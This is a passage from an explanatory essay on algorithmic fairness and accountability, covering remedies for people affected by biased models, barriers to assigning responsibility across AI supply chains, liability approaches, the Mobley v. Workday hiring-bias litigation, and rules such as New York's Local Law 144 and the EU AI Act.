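In the mortgage example, the lender treats the problem as one of sorting applicants correctly. Free help with appeals could narrow the final gap without changing the model. Help with deposits might do more for group B than a lower threshold, because 14% of approved borrowers in group B already default, compared with 3% in group A, and a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank.

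### What formal measures are still good for

Measurement is still useful. The dispute over COMPAS would have been much vaguer if ProPublica and Northpointe had not each named a measure that others could check. Baumann connects measures with philosophical theories for a similar reason, to bring out the moral choices engineers make implicitly when they write code.

An organisation can also act on a measure of fairness now. A lender can't set the wages in its city, but it can find out whether it refuses creditworthy people from one group more often, and stop doing so. Amsterdam's officials committed themselves to a measure before the pilot, so they had to answer for a specific result. It is much easier to claim to have kept a vague promise, such as one to "consider the social context".

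The critics mostly accept this. Selbst and colleagues don't reject mathematical definitions of fairness, but they suggest asking whose problem each one solves. They worry that researchers will declare fairness solved once a model satisfies a formula, and that the people affected by the model will have had little say in choosing that formula. Hoffmann likewise presents the limits of this work as a starting point for better research.

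The mortgage lender should therefore report its approval rates and the results of appeals alongside its equal error rates.

### What a person is owed when nobody can explain the decision

All the measures so far describe groups or pairs of people, but an individual who loses a job or a benefit also has a claim of their own. Selbst and colleagues point out that the law is largely concerned with procedure. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is identical.

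A person can first ask for the reason behind a decision. If the decision relied on a score from a large neural network, there may be nobody who can explain what produced that score. The organisation can still disclose the features, the label and the error rates. These don't explain the individual decision, but the person can use them to challenge its basis.

Sometimes the reason for a decision is chance, as when equally accurate models disagree about a defendant. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that an arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone by itself. A firm with more good applicants than jobs has to turn some of them away, and an applicant rejected for an arbitrary reason can try elsewhere. In their view, the moral problem arises when many institutions use the same algorithm, or algorithms based on the same data, so that a person arbitrarily rejected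 by one is rejected by the others too.

The pymetrics records suggest that real applicants face a milder version of this. Testing a single employer would not reveal it, because an employer that shares a model with others may reject no more people than one that decides independently.

Creel and Hellman propose adding some randomness so that the same people don't lose every time. This makes sense when the evidence can't distinguish between applicants. It is harder to defend when hiring a surgeon if one candidate is clearly better. Randomness leaves each employer with the same number of unlucky applicants but spreads the bad luck across more people.

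A person can also ask to contest the decision, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A staff member who hasn't seen the score can decide the case again, using the original evidence and whatever the applicant wants to add. Since a right to appeal mostly helps people with time and money, the organisation could review borderline refusals without waiting for a complaint. Naudts (2024) draws on Young's ideas about inclusive democracy to propose procedures through which people can express their needs and experiences and be taken seriously. On that view, the applicants in group B should have a say in how the lender uses its model, as well as a way to complain about the result.

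If the decision was wrong, the person is owed a correction, and so is anyone else affected by the same fault. A lender that reverses one refusal without checking for others has helped only the applicant who complained. Someone who has lost wages or a home in the meantime also has a claim to compensation.

Money can't repair every harm. Hoffmann gives the example of the degrading results that Google Search once returned for "black girls", which the scholar Safiya Noble documented. Compensation or a small technical change seems a hollow response to an attack on people's dignity.

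Davis and Williams, in *The Injustice of Fairness*, propose "algorithmic reparation", which would replace fairness with repair and redress as the basis of algorithmic ethics. For the mortgage lender, this could mean deliberately favouring group B to make up for the earlier refusals. Corbett-Davies and Goel, starting from very different premises, also accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. But the lender that refused the grandparents may no longer exist, and the present one could fairly object to paying for the whole repair.

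## Who answers for bias that no single person put there?

A rejected applicant may have a claim to a correction or compensation even when it is unclear who should provide it. Suppose the call centre rents its screening software from a vendor, which built it on a third company's language model. The call centre may truthfully say that it didn't design the software, the vendor that it didn't reject anyone, and the language model's developer that it has never heard of the call centre.

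### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, such as a court, a regulator or a professional body. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Maranke Wieringa, who reviewed research on algorithmic accountability in 2020, divides this definition into five parts, which Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) list in *Computer Says No* as the actor, the forum, the relationship between the two, the content of the account, and the consequences for the actor.

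A vendor that answers a rejected applicant's email with a courteous explanation still isn't accountable to her, because it was free to ignore the email and she can't penalise it for a bad answer.

Accountability differs from blame and liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. A liable party must compensate the victim, and the law sometimes requires this of people who did nothing wrong.

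### Four barriers to finding someone to blame

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. A 2022 paper by Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues applies each of them to machine learning.

The *problem of many hands* is the difficulty of identifying who caused a harm, and who is responsible for it, when many people each contributed a part. In 1996, separate teams already wrote different parts of a program, which often relied on other companies' programs. In machine learning, different people may also choose the target, collect the data, pick the type of model and select the best candidate, and they may repeat these steps many times. Many projects start from a pretrained model that was also built by many people. A developer who never specified what the pretrained model was suitable for may share the blame for a harmful use.

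The same hiring records can fit two explanations, that women were mislabelled or that they are missing from the data, and better tracing wouldn't show which is right. Cooper and colleagues are therefore too optimistic, as a general rule, when they treat tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine kinds of condition under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved, including the inability to trace a chain of causes through a system.

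Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating *bugs* as inevitable, which makes it hard to say whether anyone was at fault. Machine learning makes errors easier to excuse, because no useful model is always right. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that its developers expect to be 94% accurate. If it reaches that accuracy, they can describe every missed cancer as an expected error. The call centre's vendor could also promise 76% accuracy and deliver it, even though the model was much less accurate for group B than for group A.

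However, what counts as inevitable can change. Many researchers developed ways to reduce unfairness instead of dismissing it as an unavoidable property of statistics, and they came to expect developers to address it. Once a test for disparities is standard, a developer who skips it is easier to blame.

The third barrier is *blaming the computer*. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a bullet for a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions. People can also blame mathematics. Cooper and colleagues accuse Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, of blaming the disparity in the system's scores on the conflict between fairness measures. The accusation is only partly fair, because that conflict is real. But people, not a theorem, decided which measure COMPAS should satisfy and whether courts should use it, and a forum can ask them why.

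Companies can also blame the user, as has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot driving system. Adensamer and colleagues describe a less obvious version of this in offices, where managers introduce decision software but the staff who use it usually remain responsible for each decision. The staff have to work faster and check recommendations that they may only partly understand. Adensamer and colleagues argue that people can be responsible for such a decision only if they have the skills and knowledge to question the system, and that otherwise the organisation has created a "responsibility vacuum".

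Nissenbaum called the last barrier *ownership without liability*. Software companies insist on their property rights but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for harm. Trade secrecy makes the other barriers worse, because auditors can't find out whose decision caused a disparity if the vendor keeps them out.

### How supply chains separate knowledge from control

Responsibility for bias is harder to trace when the people who contributed to it work for different companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who adapts it for a particular use, the user who operates it, and the recipient who experiences the result. The table applies these roles to the call centre.

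| | Probably knows | Probably doesn't know | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the language model | The model's general weaknesses | Which employers use it, and for which jobs | The language model |
| Vendor (deployer) | How the software turns a CV into a score | Weaknesses the developer hasn't disclosed | The instructions, features and settings |
| Call centre (user) | The job, the applicants and the final decisions | Weaknesses in the model or the software | The threshold, and whether to use the software |
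| Applicant (recipient) | Her own qualifications | Almost everything else | Nothing |

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the user may not know about a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products interact. Their account draws on Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, who argued in 2023 that each company in a supply chain can see only so far along it. They call this limit the "accountability horizon".

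Engineers may also decide that what happens elsewhere in the chain isn't their job. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a study published in 2023. Many did not think they had the power or responsibility to answer ethics guidelines' questions about possible harms. They worked on one module, and other people would decide how to use it. We can't tell from 27 interviews how common this attitude is, but we can see how a conscientious engineer might come to hold it.

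AI supply chains are poorly documented. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to collect more than 13,000 public documents and a language model to extract the relationships described in them. Starting from 36 developers of large models, they found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after stricter filtering. The resulting network contains loops, because a company can both supply another and depend on it.

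Cen and colleagues say that mapping these links is a necessary step towards accountability because it can show where regulation would be most effective. But their map relies on news articles, press releases and company blogs, which leave out private deals, and it is most complete around the largest developers. It would probably omit the contract between a call centre and the vendor that screens its applicants, the link a rejected applicant most needs to know about.

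### Three ways to assign responsibility

The law could give each organisation duties that suit its role, make one of them pay regardless of fault, or require all of them to keep records.

| Approach | What it demands | What an injured person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Duties by role | Each organisation takes proper care over the part it controls | Which organisation failed in its duty, and that this caused the harm |
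| Strict liability | A specified party compensates victims even if it took every precaution | That the system caused the harm |
| Documentation | Each organisation records what it did and why | Nothing, but the records can support another claim |

Reed and colleagues favour duties that reflect each organisation's contribution to a risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The user would remain primarily responsible. (Microsoft, which sells AI models and cloud services, funded the research. A rule that leaves the user primarily responsible may suit such a company, but the paper also argues for extending regulation to suppliers.)

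The result can still be biased even if everyone fulfils such duties. If two vendors had supplied the employer's typing and spelling tests, each would have found no disparity in its own test, and neither could have seen the disparity caused by requiring applicants to pass both. Someone therefore needs to have a duty to test the whole process, and usually only the employer can do that.

*Strict liability* removes the need to find out who was at fault. Cooper and colleagues support it for a range of harms that many people contribute to. They would hold liable whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which gives that party a strong reason to take care and keeps victims from having to accept their losses as bad luck.

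With bias, however, it can be hard to tell who the victims are. In the call centre's invented figures, the model rejects 160 of the 600 suitable applicants in group B. If it rejected them at the same rate as suitable applicants in group A, it would reject 60. Because of the disparity, 100 people miss out on an interview, but nobody can say which 100 of the 160. A court could award all 160 people 62.5% of the loss, which is their average chance of being among the 100, but it would still need to know which of the rejected applicants were suitable.

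Strict liability may also fall on a company that can't fix the problem. A small employer could be liable for a fault in a language model that it can neither inspect nor change. It could try to use its contracts to recover the damages from its suppliers, but it would have little bargaining power against a large developer.

Documentation is useful because organisations can keep records before anyone knows whether a system is biased. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal by Cobbe and colleagues called *reviewability*. Organisations would record relevant information throughout the process, starting with the problem they want to solve and the system's likely effects on people. The records would cover people's decisions as well as the technology. Such records would have helped in Barcelona, where nobody had kept the analysts' search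 terms.

But records have no consequences by themselves. An organisation chooses what to write down, and it has a reason to write down less if it expects someone to use the records in court. It may also have legal grounds for withholding its records from the people who need them.

### Does a claimant have to locate the cause?

To win a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the US law on employment discrimination, a claimant ordinarily has to locate the cause of a disparity, at least roughly, by showing that a particular employment practice produces it. Evidence that an employer hires fewer women is not enough on its own. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, and the claimant can respond by proposing a less discriminatory alternative.

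In 1991, Congress added an exception under which a court may treat an employer's whole decision-making process as one practice if the claimant can show that the elements of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis" (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)(1)(B)).

The exception could matter a great deal for trained models, because their parts don't have separate effects. In the two-unit network, the effect of a career gap depended on the applicant's typing mark. A claimant can therefore argue that she should not have to identify which feature, weight or layer caused the disparity.

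An employer might reply that engineers can separate the effects of a model's features, for example with Shapley values. The claimant could answer that different versions of the Shapley method can attribute the same score to different features. If experts can't agree on how much each feature contributed, that is evidence that the elements aren't separable.

The exception could also apply to a process that combines software and people. If an employer kept no record of which applicants the software ranked low and which ones a recruiter ignored, the two stages may be impossible to separate. The lack of records would help the claimant, at least on this point. An employer with a full record of every stage would have a stronger argument that the claimant must identify the stage responsible, but she could use its data to do so.

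The typing and spelling tests are a harder case because the employer has separate scores for each. It can argue that the tests are separable and that neither has a disparate impact. The claimant's best answer may be that she doesn't need the exception, because the practice she is challenging is the rule that applicants must pass both.

To use the exception, the claimant has to prove that the elements are inseparable, which may require access to the system. She still has to show that the process as a whole causes a disparity. If she wins, the court can order the employer to stop using the process, but it may have no basis for specifying a lawful version.

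The exception is part of Title VII, which covers race, sex, religion and national origin but not age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court kept the older and stricter rule for the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, so someone who claims age discrimination has to isolate the specific practice responsible. The definition of a "practice" is therefore especially important in the best-known American case about hiring software, because the largest group of claimants is suing over age.

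### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a company that sells human-resources systems, and that every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Mobley's first complaint failed in January 2024, partly because it didn't sufficiently identify specific practices that caused a disparity, according to the case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. He amended it, and Workday again asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).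 At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they could plausibly amount to a violation.

Workday argued that discrimination law didn't cover it because it was a software vendor. But the relevant statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates, even if software performs that function instead of a person. By contrast, if an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and discards the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet isn't its agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

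Lin illustrated the problem with a hypothetical tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The vendor knows this, but the employers who use the tool don't. The employers have not intentionally discriminated, and if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that companies could then escape liability by saying the function "has been handed over to someone else".

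However, she dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination. Under the precedents she applied, knowing that a policy harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. A claimant will therefore usually have to rely on disparate impact when a model has picked up a bias that nobody wanted.

Lin accepted Workday's use of algorithmic screening tools as the specific practice at issue, even though the tools vary between employers, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they share a discriminatory component. Mobley did not have to identify that component.

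The evidence of a disparity was thinner. Lin compared Mobley's 100 rejections to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants like him. The comparison is statistically weak because 100 applicants would differ in many ways, while Mobley's applications all shared his qualifications and work history, any of which might have put employers off. His record also can't show whether race, age or disability was responsible. It may have been enough to justify looking at Workday's data, which was the question before the court, but it would be poor evidence at a trial.

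Scherer, a commentator quoted in Law360's *4 Takeaways As Hiring Bias Suit Over Workday AI Proceeds*, thinks the ruling will probably cover Workday but may not cover a company that sells only an automated assessment and is less involved in its customers' hiring.

### Can thousands of applicants sue together?

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers those who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. One tool rates how well an applicant's skills match a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that allegedly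 widespread discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from the people affected.

Her reasoning partly solves the problem of identifying the victims. She recognised having to compete on an unequal footing as an injury, so applicants can ask the court to stop the practice without proving that they would otherwise have got the job. To claim money, each applicant may have to show that they were in a position to compete for the job.

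Lin also held that the group could rely on the tool's overall effect, even if some employers showed no disparity. This makes it easier to sue together, but pooled figures can also hide disparities. Pymetrics' pooled figures looked acceptable although many individual positions had adverse impact, and a defendant could use a similar average to argue that its software is fair.

In May 2026, a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs' request for data from Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the judge refused because Workday's attorneys had curated the data, which brought it under attorney-client privilege. A company can thus test its system for bias and lawfully keep the results from people who say the system harmed them. The argument for this protection is that companies might test less if plaintiffs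 could use every result against them.

Other rulings in 2026 went against Workday:

- In March, Lin ruled that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- In June, she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under this law Workday can be liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

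By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments.

Workday says there is no single practice to judge, because two companies built the three features at issue, trained them on different data, and let each customer decide whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. If Lin agrees and breaks up the group, each person would have to sue alone and show how the software had affected their applications.

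Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens the claim that the software caused those particular rejections. It is weaker evidence about older applicants in general, because people who join such a lawsuit are likely to have been unsuccessful with both kinds of employer. A better test would be whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants is wider at employers that use the features.

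That test requires applicants' ages. Workday says that the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include them, and that the plaintiffs' expert neither analysed age nor gave an opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age when notifying applicants. Graduation years, which might let a model discriminate against older people, could also help to detect that discrimination.

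The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. As of December 2026, nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### What regulators require

Public rules could spare individuals a long search for evidence. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to automated tools that replace or heavily influence a hiring decision. An employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias before using it and every year after that. The employer must also publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

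The law does not set a minimum impact ratio or require anyone to explain or correct a low one. It does not cover age or disability, so these audits would not test most of what the plaintiffs allege against Workday. An audit can also combine data from several employers, which may hide bias in individual jobs. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools are influential enough for the law to apply.

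*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation. But they have little effect if nobody looks for violations. In December 2025 the New York state comptroller published an audit that found the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. Applicants can hardly complain about a tool that was never disclosed to them, so relying on complaints will miss the employers that disclose least.

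Since October 2026, according to Mills, Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes the resulting legal landscape as "fractured". The EEOC had cited its own guidance on AI in hiring when it opposed Workday's request to dismiss Mobley's suit. It later deleted that guidance, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main credit regulation, and in June the Justice Department issued a narrower reading of Title VII.

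An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact cases themselves. But they lose the help of a government agency that can demand records, which matters most when the evidence is on a vendor's computers.

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those used for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. The developer of such a system, whom the Act calls the provider, must examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Under strict conditions, the provider may use sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose.

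Under the EU's AI Act, an employer that uses a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, keep the logs it generates automatically and tell applicants that it is being used. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, but the Act gives rejected applicants no right to compensation. The duties for hiring and credit systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

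Older European law offers another answer to opacity. In a 1989 case about the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, the European Court of Justice ruled that if employees couldn't understand a pay system, and women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. The women did not have to work out which part of it had lowered their pay. The same reasoning could apply to an employer with an opaque hiring model, although a rejected applicant would first need figures showing a disparity, and often only the employer has them.
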